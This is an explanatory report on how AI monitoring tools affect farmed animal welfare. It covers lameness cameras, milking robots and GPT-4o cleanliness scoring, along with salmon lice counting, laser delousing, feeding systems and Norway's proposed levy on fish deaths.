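Facial pain scoring starts from scales that vets developed for human observers. The scale for sheep covers five parts of the face: the eyes, ears, cheeks, nose, and lips and jaw. An observer gives each part 0 if it looks normal, 1 if slightly abnormal and 2 if markedly abnormal. Noor, Almeida and colleagues (2025) automated this scoring in *Sheep Facial Pain Assessment Under Weighted Graph Neural Networks*. One model finds the parts of the face in a photograph and scores them. A second groups parts that are close together or have similar scores,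 calculates a weighted average for each group and converts the total into a percentage of the maximum.

In a simplified example with equal weights, if a sheep's ears and eyes each score 2, her nose scores 1 and the other two parts score 0, the total is 5 out of a possible 10, so her pain score is 50%.

The system's accuracy was 92.71%. The researchers took images from existing collections, trained the models on 80% of them and used the other 20% for testing and validation. Accuracy could be lower on new farms with other breeds, lighting and camera angles. It was also measured against labels that people gave to the faces, so a high score means that the software's output matches those labels and doesn't show how much pain the sheep felt.

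Researchers have also tried general-purpose AI models, which need no special training for the task. *AI for One Welfare* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, given instructions from the Welfare Quality protocol, could judge whether parts of a cow were clean or dirty. The model judged eight test photographs of each body part, ten times each. With the best image preparation, its accuracy was 71% for hind legs and 52% for udders, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified every dirty hind leg but also called more than half of the clean ones dirty.

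GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. Such models can also give inconsistent answers. Rault (2026) presented three of their analyses of how lameness in chickens relates to how far the birds range outdoors. In the first analysis, 65.7% of the birds that ranged least were lame, compared with about 69% in the second and 42.4% in the third, for which the model's memory had been wiped. In both the first and third analyses, birds that ranged more often were less likely to be lame. A farmer could perhaps rely on that general pattern, but not on the exact percentages.

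### False alarms when a problem is rare

A detector's sensitivity is the share of affected animals that it flags. Its specificity is the share of unaffected animals that it correctly leaves alone. A farmer who gets an alert wants to know something else, which is how likely the alert is to be right. That also depends on how common the problem is:

*Share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × share affected) ÷ [(sensitivity × share affected) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share affected)]*

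In a study of ten dairy farms cited by Hudson and colleagues, the best model detected mild lameness with 72% sensitivity and 78% specificity. Suppose a detector with those figures screens 1,000 cows. Lameness of any degree often affects 20 to 30% of a herd, so the first column below uses 25%. Lavrijsen-Kromwijk, Demba and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany*, found severe lameness in an average of 0.6% of cows on 32 farms, and the second column uses that figure.

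| Among 1,000 cows | Any lameness (25%) | Severe lameness (0.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Affected cows | 250 | 6 |
| Affected cows flagged | 180 | 4 |
| Other cows flagged | 165 | 219 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 52% | 2% |

For the common condition, about half of the alerts are right. For the rare one, the farmer would have to examine 223 cows to find four, and would still miss two. A real camera should do better than this, because a severe limp is easier to recognize than a mild one. But even with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, only about one alert in ten would be right, because the system would wrongly flag 5% of the 994 healthy cows, or about 50.

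One remedy for false alarms is to wait for a second alert. If a camera scores each cow daily and its errors are independent, requiring two flags in a row would cut the false alarms in the second column from 219 to 48. The number of severely lame cows flagged would fall from four to three. The errors probably aren't independent, because a cow that isn't lame but walks unusually will walk the same way the next day, so false alarms would fall by less. Each lame cow would also wait another day.

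The other remedy is to raise specificity, which would have to reach about 99.6% for half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity. But raising specificity can lower sensitivity. The mastitis detector that almost never flags a healthy cow misses about half or more of the sick ones.

Accuracy is also misleading when a condition is rare. On a farm where 0.6% of cows are severely lame, a broken camera that never sends an alert is right about 99.4% of them. Farmers Weekly reported that Jude Capper of Harper Adams University told a farming conference about a system that predicts lameness up to three weeks ahead with 93% accuracy. A farmer can't tell how many of its warnings would be correct without knowing its sensitivity, its specificity and how many cows are lame.

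False alarms matter for the animals because people stop responding to alerts. In a study of disease alerts that Tuyttens and colleagues cite, dairy farmers checked the cow after about one alert in five. This may be neglect or a reasonable response to a system that is usually wrong.

### How well the tests carry over to other farms

Two results in the review by Hudson and colleagues show how much test conditions matter. A model that combined images of cows' faces with movement data was 99.55% accurate in a 21-day study of six cows. The model in the ten-farm study, which used data that dairy farms already collect, was 75% accurate. The two systems differ in other ways, but a model can easily learn the peculiarities of six cows, and Hudson and colleagues warn that tests on one farm tend to overstate accuracy.

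External validation tests whether a system can detect poor welfare on farms that were not used to develop it. Reviews published in 2021 found that only 14% of the systems on sale for assessing dairy cow welfare had been validated this way. For pigs, 23% of publications reported proper validation, while Baxter and colleagues cite a figure of 5% for products on sale.

More recent reviews use different measures, but they don't suggest that the gap has closed. Trabachini, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Livestock Farming Applied to Swine Farms*, analysed 75 articles published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 20 assessed equipment and only four examined how reliable the systems were. Trabachini and colleagues say that many products still lack external validation. *AI for One Welfare* makes the same criticism of livestock technology in general and adds that independent third-party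 tests are often missing.

Even a good test needs something reliable to compare the system with. For lameness this is usually a human observer, and observers often disagree. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In one study of lameness scoring, the average kappa was 0.48 before the observers were trained and 0.52 afterwards. M&S says its algorithm performs to the same standard as a trained welfare assessor, according to FarmingUK. Even if that is true, the algorithm could still make many errors. A camera's advantage may lie more in checking every cow every day by the same rule than in accuracy.

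### What the studies leave out

In the November 2026 review *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming*, the 100 studies are spread unevenly across the EU's proposed welfare indicators.

| EU indicator | Studies |
|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 27 |
| Heat or cold stress | 20 |
| Disease | 13 |
| Walking | 12 |
| Body condition | 8 |
| Deaths | 5 |
| Injuries | 5 |
| Comfort when resting | 3 |
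| Metabolic health | 3 |
| Individual or group housing | 3 |
| Indoor stocking density | 1 |
| Relationship with people | 0 |
| Antimicrobial use | 0 |

The figures for behaviour look better than critics might expect, but they include feeding, drinking, walking and resting, which also interest a farmer who cares only about growth. Many of the behaviour studies record what animals do without establishing how they feel.

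Some of the gaps are easy to explain. Vets already record antibiotic treatments, and farmers can calculate stocking density from the number of animals and the floor area. The gaps matter more if retailers or regulators start to judge farms by sensor data. A dashboard built from the best-studied measures would include temperature and movement but could omit crowding, which strongly affects both.

Among the review's studies of how to assess welfare, 24 measured surface temperature, 21 measured heart rate and 20 measured breathing rate. Only one measured oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have linked to friendly contact and positive feelings. A racing heart can result from fear, pain, heat or exercise, so the review recommends interpreting heart rate together with other evidence.

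These counts describe the review's sample, not the whole field. The reviewers searched one database and excluded many articles, some for lacking bodily measurements or an accessible full text.

### Do cows do better?

One of Dawkins's three conditions for smart farming to benefit animals is evidence that it improves their welfare on commercial farms. To get that evidence, researchers have to compare animals whose keepers get sensor alerts with similar animals whose keepers don't. The Oklahoma feedlot trial made this comparison for respiratory disease and found earlier treatment but no clear difference in total deaths.

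The most relevant experiment on lameness used a vet instead of a camera. Gundelach, Schulz and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Increased Vigilance for Locomotion Disorders on Lameness and Production*, divided the cows on a farm in northern Germany into two groups. A vet scored how the cows walked every week and treated lame cows early in one group of 99, while the other group got the farm's usual care. Early treatment significantly shortened lameness, so fewer cows were lame at any one time.

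This supports the optimists' central assumption that earlier detection can spare cows pain. But the vet also treated the lame cows, whereas a camera only finds them. Researchers don't appear to have published a comparable trial of lameness cameras, in which some farms or cows get the alerts and others don't. The studies that Hudson and colleagues reviewed mostly measure how well the systems detect lameness.

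There is more evidence on milking robots. More than 38,000 farms worldwide use these robots, which remove the need to herd cows to the parlour two or three times a day.

Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues compared 32 German farms that had automated milking, feeding, dung removal and bedding to different degrees. One assessor visited each farm once between October 2023 and April 2024 and applied the Welfare Quality protocol, which scores each aspect of welfare from 0 to 100.

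| Average score | 10 farms with little or no automation | 12 highly automated farms | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | 85.7 | 87.4 | No |
| Good housing | 74.4 | 85.9 | No |
| Good health | 39.2 | 41.6 | No |
| Appropriate behaviour | 29.3 | 38.5 | Yes |
| Relationship with people (part of behaviour) | 56.9 | 74.6 | Yes |
| Positive emotional state (part of behaviour) | 48.9 | 69.4 | Yes |

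Overall ratings didn't differ, and 29 of the 32 farms got the same one. But the automated farms had better behaviour scores, and their cows let the assessor come closer before they moved away. Critics expect automation to make animals more afraid of people. An earlier study that Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues cite also found that cows let people come closer after farms installed milking robots, even though the farmers spent less time with them. This is probably because the farmers walked slowly among the cows instead of herding them to the parlour. On dairy farms, then, automation may not leave people with only the unpleasant jobs, as some worry, because the machine takes over a job that cows disliked.

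The study's assessor could see how automated each farm was, which could have biased the score for emotional state, since that score depends on an observer's impression of the cows' body language. Farmers who buy robots may also differ from other farmers in wealth, skill or the age of their barns. None of the farms let cows out to pasture, so the study doesn't show how robot barns compare with grazing.

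The highly automated farms had no severely lame cows, probably because they cleaned the walkways at least once an hour, while the least automated farms cleaned them at most twice a day. Some of the highly automated farms also had robots that spread fresh bedding, which may have helped. AI probably had little to do with the result, since a scraper on a timer would keep the floor just as clean.

Automated milking alone had no clear effect on health in this study. Other studies have variously found that udder health improved, worsened or did not change. In *Minimally Invasive Markers of Stress and Production Parameters in Dairy Cows*, researchers followed a farm before and after it installed a voluntary milking system. They expected lameness to fall because the cows would stand less and make fewer sharp turns, but it rose slightly, possibly by chance. The new layout left too little room for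 the regular footbaths that had helped prevent foot infections in the old parlour.

### After the alert on pig and chicken farms

Cough monitors could raise or lower antibiotic use. If staff treat an outbreak while it is confined to one pen, fewer pigs may need medicine. But if a farm medicates the drinking water for a whole room after every alert, false alarms would increase antibiotic use. None of the 100 studies in the EU indicator review examined antimicrobial use with these technologies, and no controlled trial appears to have settled whether cough monitors raise or lower it. The pig studies described above measure whether the monitor detects disease, not whether the pigs then suffer less from it.

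The evidence for broilers is at a similar stage. Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that movement in the first days of life helps to predict later deaths. They suggest that farmers could use these warnings to intervene sooner or choose better hatcheries, and both seem plausible. But the study didn't give the warnings to some farmers and withhold them from others, so it can't show whether the warnings saved any birds.

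A prediction on day three may also come too late to help that flock. If the chicks left the hatchery in poor health, the farmer may be able to do little for them, and the benefit would go to later flocks bought from a better supplier.

McDonald's and the Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research fund welfare monitoring through the SMART Broiler programme, which had awarded $5.5 million to nine projects by May 2025. Some were then being tried on commercial farms, according to NCC Washington Report's *smart broiler improved welfare means better margins* (2025), and the foundation was asking for proposals to evaluate the programme's impact.

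An evaluation could be simple. Many broiler farms have several similar houses. Researchers could install cameras in all of them, send the farmer alerts from only half, and have people who don't know which houses those are compare deaths, leg sores and gait at slaughter age. Because every house would have cameras, the two groups would differ only in whether the farmer received alerts.

### New systems and satisfied farmers in Britain

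FarmingUK reported in September 2026 that M&S is introducing software to monitor cows on the 46 dairy farms that supply it. The software tracks how cows walk, lie, feed and socialize, and how much fat they carry, and combines the results into a "cow comfort score". During trials, farmers used the data to change the bedding for individual cows, adjust feeding times so that cows spent less time standing, and redesign some stalls.

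These changes are encouraging because they address the causes of discomfort, not just the symptoms. Some farmers used monitoring to improve their housing, whereas critics say farms will use it to cope with bad housing. But the report gives no figures for lameness, injuries or lying time before and after. Even if it did, M&S is equipping all of its farms, so it would have no farms to compare them with unless some got the system later than others. Independent vets already check the farms in person, and their scores could measure outcomes without relying on the cameras.

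The egg company Noble Foods is at an earlier stage. In a two-year project with the technology firms AgriSound and Aviasenze, and with funding from the government agency Innovate UK, it is recording hens on a free-range farm in East Yorkshire and in one of its own barns. FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026) reports that the team nicknamed the system the "Happy-o-Meter", but the project is still testing whether changes in the hens' sounds reveal changes in their health, behaviour or surroundings. If they do, someone would still have to test whether hens are healthier or more contented when farmers get this information.

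Cattle cameras in Australia are also still in development. *Cattle health cameras being developed to support pen riders, not replace them* (Burton, 2026) describes work on two Queensland feedlots to help pen riders find sick animals sooner.

In an online survey of UK and Irish farmers, run by the research firm Kynetec and reported by Farmers Weekly, about 126 farmers used smart technology. Of these, 76% said it had improved health and welfare, 70% reported less work and 64% reported greater productivity.

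The opinions of about 96 farmers can't show how large the improvement was or what caused it, although the farmers may be right and know their animals better than a survey company does. A farmer who buys collars may also hire a better vet or rebuild the barn in the same year. Farmers who paid for expensive equipment have a reason to believe it works, and those who gave up on a system would no longer count as users. The question also combined health with welfare, so a farmer whose cows have less mastitis could truthfully agree even if the cows were as bored or crowded as before.

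### When the equipment does harm

Monitoring can also leave animals worse off. The most direct harm comes from devices that animals wear, such as the location tags that injured chickens and later harboured mites. Hudson and colleagues report that sensors on dairy cows can loosen or break when the cows rub against things, groom or bump into one another. Cameras and microphones avoid these problems, which is a good reason to prefer them where they work as well.

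Machines that move around or deliver feed can disturb animals in less obvious ways. Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues cite studies with mixed results on feeding robots. Some found that cows spread out more evenly along the feed table when fresh feed arrived more often, while two found that cows spent less time lying down. After one group of farms introduced manure robots, the cows' heart rates became less variable, which can be a sign of stress, but their stress hormones didn't change. Cows seem to get used to these machines.

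Milking robots can be hard on lame cows. In a conventional parlour someone brings the cows in, but with a robot they have to walk to it on their own, which lame cows do slowly. They may have to walk to their feed as well. *Unlocking insights*, an analysis of the research on robotic milking, warns that lame cows may eat less and that delayed milking can damage their udders. They also set off more alarms for late milking, and the farmer then has to fetch them.

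Faulty or badly matched equipment can also harm animals by failing to send an alert. *AI for One Welfare* warns that people who rely heavily on automated monitoring may spend less time observing their animals. It is unclear how often this happens on farms, and both M&S and Noble Foods describe their systems as an addition to in-person checks. The danger is greatest where staff have cut those checks to save labour. In the infection experiment where the cough monitor never sounded an alarm, researchers were examining the pigs anyway. On a farm that relied on the monitor, staff could have assumed the pigs were well.

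## Automation on fish and shrimp farms

Salmon farmers see even less of their animals than poultry farmers do. *Precision farming in aquaculture* (Burke, Nikolic and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scottish farm with an average of 84,000 salmon in each cage. Every week or two, staff took ten fish from a cage to check their health, and the rest stayed out of sight. Checking more fish this way would mean more handling, which stresses fish and can injure them. A camera can film thousands of fish without touching any, so monitoring could in principle help fish more than it helps land animals.

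### Who sells the systems and who uses them

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, has published two of the three planned parts of *How AI is Affecting Farmed Aquatic Animals*, a series for animal advocates and their funders. The third part, on welfare, does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

The first part of *How AI is affecting farmed aquatic animals* (Williamson, McAuliffe and McKay, December 2025) identified 91 companies with AI products on the market that could affect the welfare of farmed fish, shrimp or shellfish. The most common function was managing stock and growth (59% of companies), followed by health and disease (45%), operations and planning (41%), water quality (40%) and feeding (38%), with many companies serving several functions. Feeding was the least common of these even though feed makes up 47 to 69% of costs in the five farm budgets compared. Williamson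 and colleagues suggest that farmers may hesitate to let a machine control their largest expense.

The researchers searched in English for about 115 hours and counted a product only if its maker used a term such as "AI" or "machine learning". China produced 56% of the world's farmed aquatic tonnage in 2022, but they found only three companies there, so the search may have missed a large part of the industry. Makers mentioned carp for only two products, though carp account for about a quarter of world production.

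*How AI is Affecting Farmed Aquatic Animals* (Williamson, McAuliffe and Moulange, 2026), the second part of the series, then looked at where farms use these products. It left out companies that work mainly in other industries and traced 66 specialist companies to 71 countries. Norway had the most companies (24), followed by Chile (20). A single trial counted as much as a hundred installations, so the map shows how far the products have spread, not how many farms use them.

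For that, Williamson and colleagues relied on interviews with three experts, only one of whom specializes in shrimp.

| Estimated share using any AI tool | All producers | Top producers |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon | About 15% | 75% or more |
| Shrimp | 5–10% | 20–30% |

These figures are shares of producers, and the share of animals is probably much higher. Suppose 100 companies farm salmon and the ten largest raise 80% of the fish. If eight of those ten and seven of the other 90 use AI, 15% of companies use it, but they raise about two-thirds of the fish. The Norwegian company Stingray, which makes lasers that kill lice, says its system alone covers 20 to 25% of Norway's farmed salmon.

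The experts said an unclear return on investment is the main obstacle for farms. Tools with an obvious financial benefit have spread furthest, as on dairy farms.

### Estimating biomass and choosing when to slaughter

In salmon farming, the most widespread use of AI under water is biomass estimation, which calculates how much fish a pen holds. A camera films fish as they swim past. Software finds each fish in the image, measures it and converts the measurements into a weight. Multiplying the average weight by the number of fish gives the biomass:

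*Biomass = average weight × number of fish*

The number of fish is also uncertain. According to the experts, farms' initial counts can be wrong by 5 to 20%. Suppose a farm's records show 100,000 fish in a pen, the camera correctly estimates their average weight at 3 kilograms, and the farm feeds them 1% of their total weight a day. If the pen really holds 90,000 fish, the farm will give them 3 tonnes of feed a day when they need 2.7. If it holds 110,000, they will get too little.

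Farms use automation to protect and increase the value of their stock. Biomass data help them decide how much to feed and when to slaughter each group. One expert explained that farms can slaughter weaker groups first, before the fish die and become unsaleable, and leave healthier groups in the sea to grow. Earlier slaughter may spare a sick fish weeks of illness. Cameras also replace some of the handling needed to weigh fish.

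The same calculation can favour keeping fish in the water while some of them die. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pen holds 100,000 salmon worth $30 each. If the farm waits another month, 4% will die of disease or injury, and each survivor will be worth $1.50 more after feed costs. The farm loses 4,000 × $30 = $120,000 from the deaths and gains 96,000 × $1.50 = $144,000 from growth. Waiting earns the farm a net $24,000, so software that maximizes profit would recommend it.

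Better estimates could also help regulators enforce limits on how many fish a farm may keep. Williamson and colleagues suggest that this could discourage farms from adopting the technology, because an accurate measurement might show that a pen is over the limit.

### Feeding by camera or sound

Fish farmers have usually calculated rations from biomass. Newer systems try to measure appetite directly. On salmon farms, a camera films the fish during feeding, and software uses their behaviour to determine whether to continue, slow down or stop. In murky shrimp ponds, underwater microphones pick up the clicks shrimp make when they eat. The feeder releases more while the clicking continues and stops when it fades, so farmers don't need to know how many shrimp the pond holds.

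Automatic feeding is the leading use of AI on shrimp farms. The shrimp expert said that producers without it increasingly struggle to compete on cost, and expected AI to be used on more than 70% of Ecuador's shrimp-farming area within five years. Salmon farms have been slower to adopt it, partly because salmon feeding is hard to model. One expert estimated that a reliable model needed 14,000 cage-days of data, such as footage of 100 cages for 140 days.

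Farms usually automate feeding to get more growth from less feed. This can benefit the animals, because a system that adjusts feed to appetite gives hungry fish more and leaves less to rot. In crowded shrimp ponds, leftover feed and excrement can produce toxic levels of ammonia and hydrogen sulphide, according to Rethink Priorities' research on shrimp welfare.

Loss of appetite can also be a symptom of disease. In one of the cages that Burke and colleagues filmed, the daily ration fell from 2.3% of the fish's body weight to 1.1% when their gills deteriorated. A feeder built only to avoid waste would respond by giving less feed, and the farm would save money while the fish got sicker. If the system also alerted staff to the change, they could find out what was wrong.

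Automatic feeders can fail badly. One of the experts described a system that switched itself on in the early hours, with nobody supervising, and released 11 tons of feed into a single cage. That is nearly four days' feed for 100,000 three-kilogram salmon eating 1% of their weight a day. The expert gave this as an example of companies selling products before they are ready. Williamson and colleagues don't report what happened to the fish. In a sea cage, currents carry away much of the uneaten feed, but in a pond or tank it would rot and use up oxygen that the animals need. A limit on how much the feeder can release in an hour would prevent most of the damage, even if the software malfunctioned.

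### Counting lice

Salmon lice are parasites that feed on the skin of salmon and can leave serious wounds. Norwegian farms must count them by hand every week on at least 20 fish per site, unless they have an exemption to use cameras. The Norwegian Food Safety Authority has granted many exemptions and is preparing general rules for automatic counting. One expert expected Norway to make automatic counting compulsory soon.

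A lice-counting camera works much like a biomass camera. The software finds a fish, searches its skin for lice and classifies them by stage of development. It then calculates the average number per fish, which the farm compares with the legal limit to decide whether to remove the lice.

The large sample reduces random error. Suppose a farm's salmon carry an average of 0.5 adult female lice each. If the lice are scattered at random, the typical error in an average from 20 fish is √(0.5 ÷ 20), or about 0.16, so the farm could easily get a result of 0.35 or 0.65. With 2,000 fish, the typical error falls to about 0.016. But filming more fish doesn't correct a systematic error. If the software misses 30% of the lice, it will report about 0.35 however many fish it films.

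Current cameras make systematic errors when counting lice. Moldal, Wiik-Nielsen and colleagues (2026) note in *Norwegian Fish Health Report 2025*, the Norwegian Veterinary Institute's annual review, that automatic counters still have difficulty with lice that have just attached and with small mobile ones. When counters miss young lice, a farm has less time to prepare before the lice mature. Moldal and colleagues want farms to combine cameras with manual checks.

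Automated lice counting is meant to help salmon farms stay below the lice limit. The fish also benefit because they are handled less and farms get earlier warning of heavy infestations. Whether the fish benefit overall depends on what the farm does when the count is too high, because the usual ways of removing lice are hard on salmon.

### How delousing harms salmon

Lice have become resistant to many medicines, so Norwegian farms mostly remove them physically. Workers crowd the salmon together and pump them through hot water, past jets or brushes, or into a bath of fresh water. The water temperatures that remove lice most effectively also harm the fish most, and researchers have found that these temperatures cause pain. In a survey of fish health workers and inspectors, a third said that 33–34 °C was the usual temperature when farms used heat alone. The Food Safety Authority announced a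 ban on the method but didn't carry it out.

In 2025, Norwegian farms reported 3,918 non-medicinal treatment weeks, meaning weeks in which a site treated at least one cage without using medicines. This was 24% more than in 2024 and the most on record. These treatments accounted for 653 of the 1,488 serious welfare incidents that farms reported at sea, yet overall mortality fell.

| Norwegian salmon in the sea | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
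|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (millions) | 54.1 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Annual mortality | 15.5% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 14.2% |

Some of the improvement seems real, since slaughter quality also rose and farms diagnosed fewer cases of some diseases. In one western region, mortality fell from 25.7% in 2023 to 15.2% in 2025 without a matching rise in other kinds of loss. But nationally, the number of fish that farms recorded as lost for "other" reasons grew from 3.4 million in 2021 to about 10 million in both 2024 and 2025, and some of those fish may previously have counted as dead. Farms are also keeping young salmon on land for longer, which shortens the period that the sea figures cover. Another 43.3 million young salmon heavier than 3 grams died in land-based facilities in 2025.

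The best evidence on causes of death comes from companies that share their records, which cover 408 sites, about half of those at sea. In 2025, they attributed 33.5% of deaths to injuries, 28.1% to infections and 27.4% to unknown causes. Treatment without medicines, which in practice means delousing, accounted for about 11% of all deaths. Unspecified handling injuries accounted for another 13%, and some of those probably happened during delousing too. Delousing was therefore linked to at least a tenth of deaths at these sites, and the share could be around twice that. It would be higher if it included fish that died of infections after delousing. Moldal and colleagues warn that the records don't represent the whole country.

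Cameras can make delousing safer by showing which fish are too weak for it. Of 77 survey respondents who had used cameras to monitor welfare, 63 said the cameras substantially helped with professional decisions. Some check what share of the fish have wounds before approving a treatment. But they reported classing a group as high risk only when more than 5% of fish have the most severe grade of wound, while under the Food Safety Authority's guidance a group is high risk if any fish have such wounds.

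Fish health workers may also struggle to act on what the cameras find. In a separate survey in 2025, only 43% felt that companies followed their advice, and one in three worried about losing work if they disagreed with a farmer about delousing.

### Killing lice with lasers

Lasers could spare salmon much of this handling. Stingray's device hangs in the pen and films passing fish. When its software recognizes a louse, the device fires a laser pulse at it. The louse absorbs the light and dies from the heat. The aim is to keep lice numbers low enough that the farm doesn't need delousing treatments. The farm's interests largely match the fish's here, because treatments cost money and kill fish.

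The evidence that lasers reduce treatments comes mainly from their manufacturer, Stingray. Its *Fish Health Report 2025* describes a study the company carried out with mathematicians at the University of Bergen and published in the journal *Aquaculture*. The study used the weekly reports that all Norwegian farms sent to the authorities in 2023. At a sea temperature of 10 °C, a site without lasers had a 10% chance of needing treatment in a given week, compared with 5% for a site with lasers. Over 60 weeks at sea, a site with lasers would have about three treatment weeks instead of six.

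In 2025, sites with lasers accounted for 23.2% of production weeks but 13.1% of treatment weeks, so their treatment rate was again about half that of other sites.

The comparison covers the whole industry under ordinary conditions, but farms chose whether to buy lasers. Stingray says that the sites with lasers had needed about as many treatments as other sites before the lasers were installed, which makes it less likely that they were just better sites. This doesn't rule out the effect of other changes the farms may have made at the same time, such as adding other protection against lice.

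An independent trial published in 2020 by researchers from the Norwegian Institute of Marine Research found no reduction in lice from the lasers over 54 days. Stingray objects that the researchers didn't use the system as intended and tested it in snorkel cages, which keep salmon away from the surface water where most young lice are. The company has since improved its equipment. One small trial can't rule out that lasers work, but no independent trial has yet tested the current version by assigning lasers to some pens and not others.

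The Veterinary Institute's survey gives some independent evidence from users, though it is weaker than a trial. The 48 respondents who shared their experience generally said that lasers worked when there were few lice or fish, or when the water was cold, and could delay the season's first treatment. They reported that lasers killed mainly mature female lice and were less effective in murky water or when algae were present. Some weren't sure that lasers worked at all. This suggests that lasers may help least in warm summers with many lice, when salmon most need an alternative.

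Lasers may also injure the fish. Preliminary results from the ContrlLaser research project show significantly more bleeding in the eyes of salmon in commercial cages with lasers, though most of it was mild. Survey respondents reported that fish avoided the beam and that more fish at some laser sites had severe cataracts in one eye. The project's researchers planned further tests for 2026.

If lasers halve the number of treatments, most salmon would probably be better off, even with some mild eye injuries. That judgement could change if the cataracts are common and lasers cause them.

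Cleaner fish, which eat lice off the salmon, could benefit too. Norwegian farms stocked about 19 million in 2025, mostly lumpfish and wrasse, and recorded 12.7 million of them as dead. Stingray reports that farms now use nearly 70% fewer cleaner fish than six years ago and that its customers use far fewer than other farms.

### A camera test for diseased gills

Burke and colleagues tested whether salmon behave differently when their gills are diseased. They filmed all the stocked cages on two farms in the Western Isles of Scotland, 13 on Farm A and ten on Farm B, for about four months in the summer and autumn of 2023. Software from Observe Technologies converted the video into an "activity" score from 0 to 100%. The score combines how many fish are in view, how fast they swim and how closely they group together. Each week, farm staff scored the gills of ten fish per cage from 0 (healthy)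 to 5 (dead tissue).

Activity rose sharply on Farm A in July and on Farm B in August. Burke and colleagues compared the two months before each rise with the two months after it.

| Average across all cages | Farm A before | Farm A after | Farm B before | Farm B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 25.6% | 43.6% | 24.9% | 32.6% |
| Score for proliferative gill disease | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
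| Daily feed as a share of body weight | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Proliferative gill disease thickens the gill tissue, making it harder for the fish to breathe. In a statistical model that also included temperature, sea lice and a second gill disease, the disease was the only factor with a clear link to the fish's activity. The fish moved towards the middle of the cage and grouped more tightly, as they do when a predator threatens them. Their eyes, fins and skin showed no significant change, so someone who checked only for visible injuries could have missed the problem.

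The researchers chose the dividing date by finding when activity rose, which makes the before-and-after difference in activity weaker evidence than it appears. The weekly link between activity and gill scores is better evidence. In the two cages with extra cameras, gill scores accounted for 42% of the variation in activity on Farm A and 62% on Farm B. But there was no farm with healthy gills for comparison, and other things also changed over the summer as the fish grew and the water warmed.

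It is also unclear whether the cameras would have given an early warning. In their discussion section, Burke and colleagues date the first gill problems on Farm A to early June, about a month before activity jumped, but elsewhere they treat the two as simultaneous. They analysed the data afterwards and sent no alerts, so the study can't show how many false alarms a farm would get or whether alerts would have helped any fish. Three of the six authors work for Observe Technologies.

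A reliable warning would be valuable because diseased gills make delousing more dangerous for the salmon. According to Moldal and colleagues, an earlier study found that salmon with amoebic gill disease had half the aerobic capacity of healthy fish, so the diseased fish cope badly with low oxygen during handling. A farm that knew about the disease could postpone treatment, choose a gentler method, or go ahead regardless to stay below the lice limit.

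### Tanks and ponds

Another way to avoid delousing is to keep lice away from the salmon. Some Norwegian farms use semi-closed pens, which draw in deeper water with fewer lice, or raise salmon to full size in tanks on land. Respondents to the Veterinary Institute's survey largely agreed that these systems reduced delousing, although only eight had experience of raising salmon to full size on land.

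Salmon in an open pen can move to warmer, cooler or better-oxygenated water, but salmon in a tank depend on pumps and controllers for their conditions. Sensors and software can hold temperature and oxygen steady, which lets the farm keep more fish in the same volume of water. Higher density also leaves less time to respond to a fault. If the fish in a tank would run dangerously short of oxygen 30 minutes after the pumps stopped, twice as many fish in the same tank would do so in about 15. A sophisticated controller can't help if it fails together with the pumps, but backup power and an independent oxygen alarm could save the whole stock.

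Norwegian incident reports are consistent with this concern. In 2025, technical failure was the main cause of 10% of serious incidents at land facilities (27 of 284), compared with 1% at sea (17 of 1,488). Most land facilities raise young fish. The figures count incidents rather than deaths, so they don't show how many fish a typical failure kills.

Shrimp farmers face a similar choice about what to do with better control. They can use it to keep more shrimp alive or to stock more of them. One shrimp producer has reportedly raised its output per acre by 50%, but a figure like this could mean either:

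*Output per acre = shrimp stocked × share that survive × weight at slaughter*

In an invented example, a farm stocks 100,000 shrimp per acre, half survive and each survivor weighs 20 grams. Each acre produces 1,000 kilograms, and 50,000 shrimp die early. If survival rises to 75%, output rises to 1,500 kilograms per acre and early deaths fall to 25,000. If the farm instead stocks 150,000 shrimp per acre and half still survive, output also rises to 1,500 kilograms, but 75,000 shrimp die early.

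A starting survival rate of one half is realistic, since Williamson and colleagues cite an estimate that around half of farmed shrimp may die before slaughter. Better monitoring could save many of them, but higher density can cancel that benefit. Rethink Priorities' shrimp research links crowding to more cannibalism, more disease and less space to rest. Some intensive farms line their ponds with plastic to stop toxic sludge building up, but the lining also prevents shrimp from burrowing, even if a controller keeps the water clean.

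### Norway's proposed levy on fish deaths

The Norwegian government wants to reduce mortality in farmed fish to about 5%. At that rate, roughly 35 million fewer salmon would die at sea each year if the number of fish stayed the same. In a white paper in spring 2025, the government proposed making farms pay a levy linked to mortality.

A levy on fish deaths could change what farms optimize without anyone redesigning the software. In the earlier example, waiting a month before slaughter earned the farm $24,000 but led to the deaths of 4,000 salmon. If the state charged $10 for each dead fish, the farm would owe $40,000 and lose $16,000 by waiting. The same profit-maximizing program would then recommend slaughtering the fish immediately. The levy would also make lasers, closed pens and gill monitoring more attractive to farms, provided they prevent deaths.

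Norway's rules show why the choice of target matters. Under its Traffic Light System, the state uses the number of young wild salmon that die from lice to decide whether farms in each coastal region may grow. This gives farms a reason to keep lice down, but the system doesn't measure how delousing affects the farmed fish. Farms that want an exemption from the regional limits may now delouse the same fish without medicines up to six times. In two western regions, some sites that received exemptions in 2025 had lost an average of up to 4% of their fish a month. At that rate, about 39% would die within a year.

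The white paper also proposes replacing limits on biomass with quotas for the lice larvae that farms release. Such a quota alone could lead to even more delousing, but a levy on deaths would give farms a reason to choose methods that the salmon survive.

A majority in Parliament supported the general direction of the white paper but postponed the most far-reaching measures until further studies were complete. The levy was therefore still a proposal when the Veterinary Institute published its report in spring 2026. The government has separately announced a regulation on the welfare of farmed fish, which it plans to consult on in 2026 and introduce from 2027.

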